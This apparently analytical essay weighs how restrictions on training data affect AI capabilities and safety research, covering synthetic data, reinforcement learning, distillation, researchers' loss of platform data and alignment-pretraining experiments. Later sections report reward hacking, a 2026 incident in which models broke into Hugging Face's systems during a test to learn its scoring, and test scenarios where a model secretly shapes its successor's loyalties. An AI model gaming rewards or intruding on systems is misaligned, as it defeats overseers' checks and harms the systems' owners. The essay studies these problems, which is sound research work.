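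A sudden jump in capabilities could be worse for safety than steady progress. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that time is most valuable shortly before AI becomes very dangerous, because researchers then have powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what they face. If a restriction held capabilities back for a year and developers then caught up in a month, safety researchers would have no more time overall and less time with advanced models.

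This can happen only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and if they can then catch up. AI Impacts doubts that they could catch up completely. A developer learns to manage a huge training run by first managing a slightly smaller one. Better models also bring in revenue, investment and skilled staff, and speed up research, so a developer that has been held back has had less of these benefits.

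Catching up may be easier with data than with computing power, though. A developer that has kept its old copies can add the missing text to its next training run without waiting for a new data centre. An appeals court could overturn a copyright ruling in a day, but a legislature could lift a restriction gradually, which would prevent most of the jump.

Licence fees are less likely to cause an overhang. AI Impacts points out that the overhang argument clearly doesn't apply to policies that make computing power more expensive, and a price on data works in much the same way. Developers don't get back the money they have paid to publishers when the fees end.

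The size of the jump also depends on how much the restriction was holding developers back. If losing half its text sets a developer back by seven weeks of growth in computing power, getting the text back can't move it forward by much more than that, unless it has learned something new in the meantime. Scarcity might push developers to find better ways of using text. If they then applied those methods to the full corpus, they could end up further ahead than they would have been without the restriction.

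Not all of these methods would carry over to training in which no text is repeated. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay made models worse at every level of computing power when each token was used only once. But computing power is growing so much faster than the supply of text that developers will probably need these methods within a few years anyway. A restriction that halved the stock of text might lead developers to start using them nine or ten months sooner.

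## Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Developers who run short of human-written text can also have a model write new training material, or give a model tasks and have a program score its attempts. Both methods require little permission from publishers, but they start from a model already trained on trillions of tokens, most of them written by people, which limits how far they can replace human text.

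### How developers make synthetic data

*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a simple synthetic data pipeline used for a family of Portuguese language models. The developers wrote prompts and added passages from 15 existing datasets to vary the results. They then had large language models write new texts and filtered out the poor ones. The result was 11.2 million texts, or about 9.3 billion tokens, on subjects where web pages were scarce or bad.

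Much of the synthetic text in pretraining is rephrased from existing text, so producing it still requires access to the originals. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), a data company generated more than 8 trillion tokens for that model's corpus, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages.

Models increasingly write tasks rather than texts for use in post-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes where DeepSeek got the tasks it used to train its model to work as an agent.

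| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Where the tasks came from | Where the model worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | A model wrote them | Real search tools |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | GitHub, a site for sharing code | Real code |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Existing problems | Real programming tools |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | A model wrote them | 1,827 synthetic environments |

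For the search tasks, DeepSeek picked obscure subjects from web pages. One model researched each subject and wrote a question with its answer, and several others tried to answer it. A checking model then searched the web and kept the question only if the original answer was right and all the others were wrong, which left hard questions with correct answers.

For the general tasks, a model filled a small database with information from the internet and wrote tools for using it. It then wrote a task, one program to solve it and another to check solutions, and made the task harder step by step. One task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant and keeps to a meal budget that depends on the hotel's price. Finding such a plan takes a long search, but a program can easily check one. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in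 100 attempts.

Tasks written by models need checking because many are broken. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of the tasks in model-written web environments could be completed. Automatic checks and repairs raised this to 90.7%. Models trained on the unrepaired tasks learned little, since many of their failures were caused by faults in the tasks.

### Model collapse

Training on synthetic text carries a well-known danger called model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how models gradually lose information about the original human text, and decline in quality, when each generation trains on the previous generation's output.

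Rare topics can disappear when models are trained on the output of earlier models. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly generates the 1,000 documents used to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, neither the successor nor any later model in the chain can learn about the disease.

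Developers can avoid model collapse by keeping the original text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that models collapsed when synthetic data replaced the real data, but not when it was added to the real data. Synthetic text is still not as good as human text. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which accumulating too much synthetic data made the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

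Another remedy is to check the model's output before retraining on it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this for linear regression (fitting a line to data). Whether retraining helps depends on the amount of checked data and on the checker's strictness and bias. A checker that always errs in the same direction passes its error on to the model. Language models are far more complicated, but *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites encouraging experiments in which a checked portion of the synthetic data worked much better than unchecked data, and sometimes better than the whole human-written dataset.

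Collapse is therefore unlikely to stop a developer that has kept its old corpus. It would be more serious if a law made developers delete their copies, because new web pages increasingly contain text written by models. DeepSeek noticed that some pages in the corpus for V3, its 2024 model, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Human text from before 2023 is becoming more valuable as a result, and anyone can still download a lot of it from Common Crawl.

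### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason

Reinforcement learning needs no example answers from people if a program can check the model's answers. The best-known early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. They gave a pretrained model problems in mathematics, programming and logic. They rewarded correct final answers and a simple format that separated the reasoning from the answer, and put no other constraints on the reasoning.

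The model wrote 16 answers to each question. The training program then compared each answer's reward, *r*, with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (*r* − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training made the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 answers are wrong, they have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question.

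The model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. It also began, without being shown how, to write much longer reasoning in which it checked its steps and tried other approaches.

The training set contained roughly 208,000 questions, judging by the number of training steps and the 1.6 passes the model made over the data. That is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, and a company that couldn't copy a set that size could buy or commission one.

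### What has followed

Developers have since spent much more on this kind of training. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek's budget for reinforcement learning exceeded 10% of its pretraining cost. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company used reinforcement learning to train a specialist model for each field, then trained a single model to imitate the specialists.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a smaller model that DeepSeek released in September 2026. The company introduced no new post-training method and attributes "essentially all" of the gains from post-training to larger and more varied collections of synthetic tasks that are easier to check. It reports that the model matches the best closed models on most tests of everyday programming and office work but still trails them on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

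Some of the clearest progress has been in mathematics. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME 2024. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports 93.1% on AIME 2025 and attributes the model's gains in reasoning to more computing power for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says that V4.1-Flash, though cheaper to run, does about as well in mathematics as the strongest open-weight models.

R1-Zero made its gains without copying worked solutions during reinforcement learning, so a shortage of new human solutions needn't stop a model from getting better at mathematics. Mathematics is also where reinforcement learning should work best, because a model can make millions of attempts and a program can reject every wrong answer with very little computation.

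The scores are weaker evidence that developers could do without human text, since R1-Zero's pretraining data already included a great deal of mathematics. Competition mathematics is also unusual because each question has a definite answer that a program can check, whereas a program can't check in the same way whether a biography is fair or a policy will work.

### When no program can check the answer

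DeepSeek-R1-Zero reasoned well but wrote badly. It scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval, a test in which a model compares answers to everyday requests. Guo and colleagues then trained DeepSeek-R1 on about 600,000 examples of reasoning and 200,000 of writing, translation and other general tasks, and also rewarded it for answers that a second model judged helpful and harmless. The finished model scored 87.6 on the same test.

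When one model scores another's answers, the model being trained can learn to produce answers that score well without being good, a problem known as reward hacking. Guo and colleagues therefore used the helpfulness and harmlessness reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final round of training. They described using reinforcement learning on a larger scale for writing and similar tasks as an open problem.

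Since then, developers have found ways to make more kinds of work checkable. *QUEST* (2026) describes models that search the web and write research reports. The developers generated 8,000 tasks without human labeling, each with a detailed list of requirements for scoring the result. The models came close to the best closed systems on eight tests and sometimes beat them. Graders can use such a list to check that a report cites a source for each claim, but probably not that its judgments are sound. Still, much professional work can be checked against a list like this.

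### What still has to come from people

Reinforcement learning starts from a model trained on human text. DeepSeek pretrained the base model for R1-Zero on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. Guo and colleagues think the mathematics and code in that corpus let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

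Reinforcement learning on its own can improve a weak ability much more easily than it can create a missing one. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 attempts will contain at least one right answer about 93% of the time. If it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, a group of 16 will contain a right answer only about 0.016% of the time, and nearly all the computing power will be wasted.

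People also supply the material for many "synthetic" tasks. DeepSeek built its software tasks from real bug reports and fixes on GitHub. For V4.1-Flash, it added failures that employees and partner companies ran into while using the model at work. *Agent-World* (2026) describes environments built around databases from the web, and *RSI-Forge* (2026) describes others made from research papers.

Most of these sources would remain available under a restriction on web text. Openly licensed code is plentiful, and a company needs only its employees' consent to record them at work. It can also pay experts to write tasks. Safety researchers outside the companies have no such staff or customers to learn from, but they can use the tasks that some groups release for free.

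New facts are harder to replace, since a model can't learn who won last week's election by practising mathematics. R1-Zero and R1 each got only about 30% of the answers right on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. A model with a search tool can look up such facts, so it may not need to train on a news article, but it does need permission to read it. Owners who block both training crawlers and the crawlers that fetch pages for users would therefore withhold more than those who only refuse training.

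### Training on a rival's outputs

The quickest way to make good synthetic data is to have a better model write it. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes an early comparison from the R1 project, in which a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6 on AIME 2024, while one trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0.

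More recently, *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generated 112,686 office tasks from 612 occupations and trained smaller "student" models on demonstrations from a stronger "teacher" model. Using a better teacher on the same tasks raised the student's Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head results, by another 235 points. A lead of that size means winning about four in five comparisons.

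AI companies often forbid others to train rival models on their outputs, which is an unusual data restriction because AI developers impose it themselves. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with all three, but others have made similar claims. A report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published with another congressional committee concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

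Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is legal and common. Anthropic calls it legitimate and says the leading companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese documents, found that developers in China were training on American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for restrictions on buying chips.

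Enforcement has been patchy. By October 2026, the US government had put no developer on its trade blacklist over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Members of Congress have proposed penalties. They have also proposed federal guidance on defences (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Companies can close fraudulent accounts, but it is much harder to stop a developer from buying other people's conversations with a model (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

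If these limits worked, they would slow followers much more than leaders. The company with the best model has no better model to copy, and it can train freely on its own model's outputs. A follower would have to discover more for itself. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, argues that this would help safety, because American developers with a longer lead over China could take more time to make their models safe. However, the limits would not by themselves make developers use the lead that way.

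The effect on safety research could easily be negative. Researchers outside the large companies often work with open-weight models, and many of the best are Chinese. If the congressional committees are right about where those models got their abilities, effective limits would leave researchers with weaker models to study. For now, open-weight models also give researchers a way around the limits. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), for example, used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher and didn't need a closed model.

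Defences against distillation can also hinder researchers. Zhou describes a change by Anthropic that stops users from editing the earlier part of a conversation, a technique that had helped them extract Claude's reasoning. The change may also block safety researchers who edit conversations to see how a model reacts, unless the company exempts them.

### Whether scarce text leads to riskier AI

Some people who worry about advanced AI oppose data restrictions because they think a shortage of text would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which they consider more dangerous than training models to imitate human text. They see imitation as fairly safe because the model picks up human concepts and ways of explaining things, so people have some idea of what to expect from it. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises the score, including methods that nobody intended or would recognise.

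Supporters of restrictions have replied that models pretrained on human text were so far ahead that models trained by reinforcement learning alone would not catch up soon, even if text became scarce. If so, a restriction would delay AI without changing the kind of AI developers build.

The supporters were right about reinforcement learning alone. The leading developers that describe their methods still begin with pretraining, and they use more text than before. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, three times as many as it used for the model behind R1-Zero. But neither side was quite right about what happened. Developers combined the two methods, adding more and more reinforcement learning on top of imitation without legal pressure to do so.

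Scarcity may still have contributed. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described reports that the leading companies were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs and were turning to reasoning models. Some prominent researchers blamed the limited supply of good text. This somewhat supports the objection, although results like R1-Zero's would surely have attracted developers even if text had been plentiful.

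Reward hacking, the main danger the objectors had in mind, has proved real and persistent, even when a program does the checking. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training models to write code that a computer can prove correct. If the specification is too weak, the proof is valid but the model earns a "correct but misaligned reward". For example, an empty list would satisfy a specification that only requires a sorted list. DeepSeek now has a separate model inspect new programming tasks for ways to cheat. The experts who reviewed the *RSI-Forge* environments were less satisfied with their resistance to shortcuts than with most of their other qualities.

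A more alarming case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb, during a security test. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that the models seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored. Training that rewards scores might encourage such behaviour, but the case doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused it, since the same models had also gone through pretraining and other kinds of training.

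The evidence on readable reasoning is more mixed. Safety researchers want to read a model's reasoning because it may reveal a bad plan before the model acts on it. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-answer. For R1, Guo and colleagues had people rewrite some of the reasoning in a natural style and used the rewrites as a template for further examples. They also added a reward equal to the share of words in the right language. The reward made R1 slightly worse at its tasks, but they kept it because users preferred reasoning they could follow.

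Reward-based training can make a model's reasoning harder to read, and developers can repair much of the damage with a small trade-off. The more readable text may still not accurately show how the model reached its answer. Guo and colleagues warn that R1's lively first-person style mostly reflects their design choices and may lead users to trust the model too much.

How much a data restriction would add to these risks depends on whether text and reinforcement learning are substitutes or complements. If text became more expensive, a developer would probably spend somewhat more on reinforcement learning. But a restriction that weakened the starting model would also make reinforcement learning less productive, especially if it removed mathematics and code. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

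My reading of this evidence would be too confident if it treated the objection as refuted, but its practical weight has fallen.

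## Platforms and archives that closed to researchers

Developers can often replace text they lose, but researchers who study one platform can't replace its posts. Twitter and Reddit ended free access to their data in 2023, and many news publishers have since blocked web archives. These closures are natural experiments that show who loses when a source of data closes.

### Twitter's new prices

Researchers could once download Twitter posts for free through the company's API (application programming interface), which lets one program request data from another. Dang reported for Reuters that the most important research tool supplied about 10 million posts a month. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter told researchers that it would end free access. It introduced paid plans in March.

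The cheapest plan Dang lists cost $100 a month and, according to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), included 10,000 posts. At that rate, 10 million posts a month would cost $100,000, and a safety group with $500,000 a year would run out of money in five months. Larger plans cost up to $42,000 a month, presumably at a lower price per post, but nearly every researcher Dang interviewed said they couldn't afford the new prices.

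The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for access to platform data, protested in an open letter that Common Dreams (2023) reprinted. It calculated that the most expensive plan would give researchers 80% less data than their earlier access to roughly a billion posts a month, at about 400 times the price. The coalition thought even a study of the 535 members of the US Congress would become unworkable.

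A former Twitter employee told Dang that the company ended free access because it urgently needed revenue. The closure wasn't mainly an attempt to stop AI training, but it still shows what happens when data becomes expensive.

### How many projects stopped

Before the letter, the coalition sent researchers a questionnaire, and they listed more than 250 projects that the new prices would put at risk. In the letter, the coalition also predicted the end of at least 76 long-term efforts, such as dashboards and software tools. Both figures were forecasts by people who were trying to persuade Twitter to change its plans.

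The second count, which the coalition made for Reuters in September 2023, is better evidence because it covers what had already happened. The 167 academic and civil society researchers who answered reported on 151 projects.

| What happened to the project | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers cancelled it | 30 | 20% |
| It stalled | 47 | 31% |
| Researchers moved it to another platform | 27 | 18% |
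| It continued | 47 | 31% |

About half the projects had stopped, at least temporarily. But the coalition had emailed the survey to its own members and several academic mailing lists, and people who had lost their data were probably more likely to answer, so the survey can't show what share of all Twitter research ended.

The survey also can't fully separate the effect of the new prices from the effect of the fear of lawsuits. Most respondents who had cancelled or paused a study blamed the API changes. But 104 of the 167 also worried about legal action, because the company, by then called X, had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate that July after the group published reports critical of the company.

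Forty-seven projects were still going, though some of their researchers expected to collect little new data. Josephine Lukito, who helped run the survey, therefore overstated the loss when she told CJR that all research on Twitter had "effectively ended". The closure did end some valuable work. Botometer, an Indiana University tool for detecting automated accounts, stopped working. A University of Notre Dame team that tracked information operations linked to China told Dang it was "flying blind".

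Meta also made access harder in 2024 by closing CrowdTangle, a tool for following posts on its platforms. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) points out that Meta has agreed to new protections for American teenagers and the British government expects similar ones, but outsiders need data to find out whether they work.

### Reddit's charges and its sales to AI companies

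The researchers in the September survey who planned to leave Twitter most often chose Reddit, which had started charging for its own data two months earlier. Reddit said it was charging to stop technology companies from taking its posts for AI training without paying, according to TechTarget's *Reddit pricing API charge explained*. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, promised that researchers would still get free access (Fortune, 2023).

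From 1 July 2023, Reddit charged heavy users $0.24 per 1,000 requests, according to a copy of its announcement posted by LvxferreM on the forum Lemmy. The developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, expected to owe $20 million a year (Popular Science, *Thousands of Reddit communities have gone dark*). Most research needs far fewer requests than Apollo, and a million would cost $240. *Reddit blackout announcements*, which presents a dataset of notices from 5,351 Reddit communities, nevertheless states that researchers could no longer collect such data without outside funding. At the published price, that claim seems exaggerated for a dataset of this size.

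Losing Pushshift was probably worse. This independent archive held posts going back to Reddit's founding, and researchers used it to study how communities changed over time. Reddit cut off Pushshift's access to new data in 2023, then worked to restore the service for verified moderators but not for researchers. Media Cloud, a tool for searching news and social media, had relied on Pushshift and on Twitter's academic API. It switched off its Reddit and Twitter searches in November 2023 (*Update to Tooling*, 2023).

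There was also a good argument for restricting Pushshift. *On TheoryOfReddit* describes how Pushshift kept posts that users had deleted, required people to request removal, and was slow to act on those requests. An archive that respected deletions would have been fairer to Reddit's users, but researchers would still have needed a way to get the older posts.

Meanwhile, Reddit sold the same kind of data to AI companies. In February 2024, as it prepared to go public, it disclosed data licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. Reuters reported that Google would pay about $60 million a year, 120 times the annual budget of the hypothetical safety group. OpenAI had already used Reddit posts to train GPT-4, according to TechTarget, and signed its own agreement in May 2024 for an undisclosed sum.

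Google and OpenAI therefore had to pay for access, but they still got the data. An AI start-up that couldn't afford such a contract was in much the same position as a university. If Reddit's restrictions slowed any developers, it was probably the small ones.

### News publishers and web archives

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, keeps dated copies of web pages that anyone can read through its Wayback Machine. Reddit announced in 2025 that it would block the archive to stop AI companies from using it to get posts that Reddit was selling, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. News publishers then did the same for similar reasons. The New York Times imposed what the Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, called a "hard block" in late 2025, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*.

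In *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, published by Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, Deck and Tameez (2026) counted the news sites that block the archive. In January 2026 they checked the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites and found that 241 disallowed at least one of the archive's crawlers. USA Today Co. owned about 80% of those 241 sites. By May their total had risen to 382, including 342 local news sites.

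Part of that rise may come from a change in method, because in May Deck and Tameez checked additional sites and included crawler names that they had not counted in January. They also kept one name that Graham says the Wayback Machine doesn't use, so some publishers may have blocked a crawler that never visits. The same problem affects an analysis cited in WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), which found that 23 major news sites blocked "ia_archiverbot", a name that is also on Graham's list of unused names. These counts are better evidence of what publishers want than of how much the archive has lost.

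Many site owners also block Common Crawl, which withholds new pages from both AI developers and the universities that rely on the same corpora.

It is less clear that blocking the Wayback Machine protects publishers from AI companies. No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from there. Publishers do have some reason for concern, since a 2023 Washington Post analysis found material from the Internet Archive in major AI training datasets. The Internet Archive says it limits download rates and watches for scraping.

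The harm to other users is easier to see. A local editor in New York State told the archive's supporters that reporting on the area depends on old articles from newspapers that have closed. Historians can't recover a page that disappears before anyone copies it, whereas a publisher can still sell its back catalogue to an AI company years later.

### Why owners shut out archives and researchers too

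Even a site owner who objects only to commercial training has good reasons to restrict archives. *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* points out that the owner's robots.txt rules apply to the original site and that an archive doesn't carry them over to its copies. An AI crawler that obeys the rules on a newspaper's site could therefore still take the same article from the Wayback Machine. If the owner sells data, a free copy also gives customers less reason to buy a licence.

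The Guardian still lets the Internet Archive's crawler in but keeps its articles out of the archive's API and filters them from the Wayback Machine's public pages. This preserves a copy while making bulk downloading harder, but it also hides the articles from ordinary readers.

The shared opt-out signal of October 2026 covers only AI training. Chowdhury proposes a file with separate rules for training, research and archiving, so a site owner could charge AI companies and admit archives for free. Crawlers would sign their requests to prove who operates them. The owner still couldn't tell whether a crawler labelled as research was collecting text for a commercial model, and could withdraw its access only after finding out.

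Better identification could also make things worse for researchers. Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in Techdirt in June 2026 that owners might admit only approved crawlers and charge them all. Owners could use the technology equally well to exempt researchers or to charge them, so the effect on researchers depends on what owners choose or the law requires.

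### Applying to Reddit for access

Reddit's research programme is supposed to make up for the closure by giving approved researchers free data, but it has been hard to get into. A researcher from Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab wrote in Fast Company Middle East that Reddit left the lab's request unanswered for months, until someone at the lab used a personal connection at the company. Members of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research got stuck in an application process that kept sending them back to the start.

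These complaints come from people who had trouble, so they aren't evidence of how often Reddit approves requests. But they do show the weakness of a voluntary exemption, which lets Reddit decide who counts as a researcher and how quickly to answer. A scientist without contacts at the company may have to wait.

### Vetted access under EU law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act creates a legal right to some of this data. It applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. One part covers public data, such as posts anyone can see. Another lets "vetted" researchers request internal data, such as records of how a platform handles reported posts.

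Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. They can request only the data they need to study "systemic risks", which include illegal content and threats to elections or children. National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators decide on requests for internal data. Most of these requests go to the Irish regulator because most large platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland.

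The scheme for internal data opened at the end of October 2025, and Catalina Goanta and Adriana Iamnitchi's team applied on the first day for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don't succeed* that the Irish regulator rejected them after about 80 working days for failing five of the seven criteria. They hadn't proved that they were researchers because their documents from two Dutch universities weren't in an official language of the authority making the decision.

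Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this but still support the scheme. They now advise universities to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start. A large university can do that, but it would be much harder for a small group.

Regulators had received 49 applications for data access under the EU's Digital Services Act by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still not approved any by mid-September, almost eleven months after the scheme opened, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Weller added that researchers studying several platforms must apply separately for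 each, and that only those at academic institutions can apply for internal data. Independent safety researchers, whom many copyright exemptions also leave out, therefore have no access to it.

The right to access public data has had more effect. The Commission has fined X and accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress while enforcing the act, including its rules on public data. Platforms still disagree with researchers about what counts as public, and they differ widely from one another in how they handle applications.

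The scheme could soon matter more for AI, because on 31 August 2026 the Commission added Reddit and ChatGPT to the list of very large services. Both have to comply by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Vetted researchers should then be able to ask OpenAI for internal data about, for example, ChatGPT's effects on children or elections. They would probably find it harder to get Reddit posts to train a model, unless they showed they needed the model to study a systemic risk in the EU.

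### How far the comparison goes

These closures hurt researchers who depended on one platform much more than they hurt the richest AI companies. But although the coalition's surveys counted research projects, there is no similar count of AI projects that developers cancelled or delayed. The conclusion that leading developers lost little therefore rests on their contracts with Reddit and on the experiments with blocked pages, which found almost no loss in small models.

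A count of projects also doesn't measure delay, because a student's dissertation and a programme that had run for ten years each count as one project. Some researchers moved to another platform and may have learned just as much there. Others can ask volunteers to donate their own social media data, a method Lukito expects to become more common.

The larger problem is that most of the affected research was on misinformation, hate speech, public health, elections, child safety and other subjects, not AI safety in the usual sense. Some of it bears on AI, because people can use language models to run fake accounts or spread propaganda, and detecting this requires real posts. But little of it was technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

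Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of safety research needs platform data and takes twice as long without it. Safety research as a whole would then take 5% longer. That could still exceed the delay to capabilities if the leading developers lose almost nothing, but the effect would be small overall and severe only for the field that needs the data.

Alignment researchers more often need a training corpus or a finished model, so Twitter's prices hardly affect them.

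## Safety experiments that change or inspect pretraining data

Some alignment researchers need a whole pretraining corpus, either to change the text and train a model on the result or to search it for the source of a model's behavior. This work is more vulnerable to data restrictions than any other kind of technical safety research, although much of it can use text that is already public or openly licensed.

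### Training models on documents about AI

Pretraining corpora contain a lot of text about AI, including descriptions of films in which machines turn on people and essays on how a model might deceive its developers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether such text makes models behave worse.

The experiment compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The first was trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, an open corpus of web pages, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. The second model's data excluded documents that mentioned AI companies, chatbots or famous evil machines, or that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". This filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, which was replaced with repeats of other pages. The third and fourth models were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AI systems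 behaved badly (third model) or well (fourth).

To measure the effect, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on AI safety articles and a textbook. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned. In one example, the model is designing its successor and could secretly make it loyal to the model's own values instead of the developers' specification. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which a model picks the misaligned action.

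For each of the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, language models wrote about 2,800 synthetic documents in which an AI faced a similar choice and acted well, and about as many in which it acted badly. Some looked like news reports or research papers, others like film plots. The full set was 15 million documents, or 11 billion tokens. Generating one batch of about a billion tokens with two cheap commercial models cost roughly $500. Tice and colleagues generated no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, so they could use those questions to test whether the effect carries over to situations that the documents don't cover.

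| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. All four models then had the same post-training on about two million example conversations and a smaller set of preferred and rejected answers. The last column gives their scores when the prompt called the model helpful, honest and harmless. The gap between the first and fourth models was still 25 points, down from 36.

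Strangely, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also ended up behaving better than the one trained on unchanged text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to remove in post-training. When they added these documents only near the end of training, the model still behaved worse than the one trained on unchanged text.

The fall to 9% probably overstates what the method would do for a real product. The documents closely match the test, and stories about kind AI companions helped much less. A model that picks the right one of two answers may still misbehave during a long task. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, ordinary open models of about the same size, scored 8% and 13% on the article questions with the same prompt, so a developer may be able to get a similar result by other means. The good documents also did not protect the models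 against later damage. After further training on bad medical advice, for example, all four models gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) found a related weakness in larger models. The researchers trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on synthetic documents about an invented shipping business whose dispatchers follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the charter and profit conflicted, one model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, it followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter when asked.

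### How much web text these experiments need

DCLM supplied about 525 billion of the 550 billion tokens in the basic recipe of *Alignment Pretraining*. An openly licensed corpus could probably replace that share for some purposes, since the filtered Common Pile is almost as large.

A licensed corpus should be good enough for testing whether added documents improve a model. It would be much less useful for testing how existing web text about AI affects a model, which is what the first two rows of the table compare. People usually discuss dangerous machines in news stories, blogs and arguments about films, and the Common Pile has few of these, so a result from it might not apply to commercial models.

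Only the experiments that remove text need a full corpus and a full training run. Researchers who just want to add documents can avoid most of the web text. Tice and colleagues also took a finished base model and trained it on 1 billion more tokens, half synthetic and half ordinary text. After post-training, its misalignment score with the same prompt was 9%, as low as when they added documents throughout training. Baines and colleagues started from open-weight models and mixed their synthetic documents with an equal amount of open training data.

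Such a run took Tice and colleagues about 20,000 hours of chip time, which they value at $35,000. The hypothetical safety group with $500,000 a year could afford 14 of them if it bought nothing else. It could not afford the 500 billion tokens of text, which would cost $15 billion at the *Bartz* settlement's rate of about 3 cents a token. Even at a thousandth of that rate, the text would cost more than 400 times as much as the training. Tice and colleagues write that their paper would not exist without the organisations that release open corpora and training software.

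Opt-outs don't stop this research, because pages already copied into DCLM stay there, but they might gradually make it less informative. Much of the writing about chatbots and AI agents dates from the same period as the blocking, so new open corpora may lack some of the text about AI that researchers most want to study. A law forcing the hosts of open corpora to delete unlicensed pages would immediately do far more damage to this research.

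The filtered model also provides a little evidence about capabilities. Removing 9.3% of the text and repeating some of the rest lowered its average score on seven standard tests from 49% to 48%. Fan and colleagues found a similar effect from removing opted-out pages, although the pages removed here were about one subject.

### Tracing behaviour to training documents

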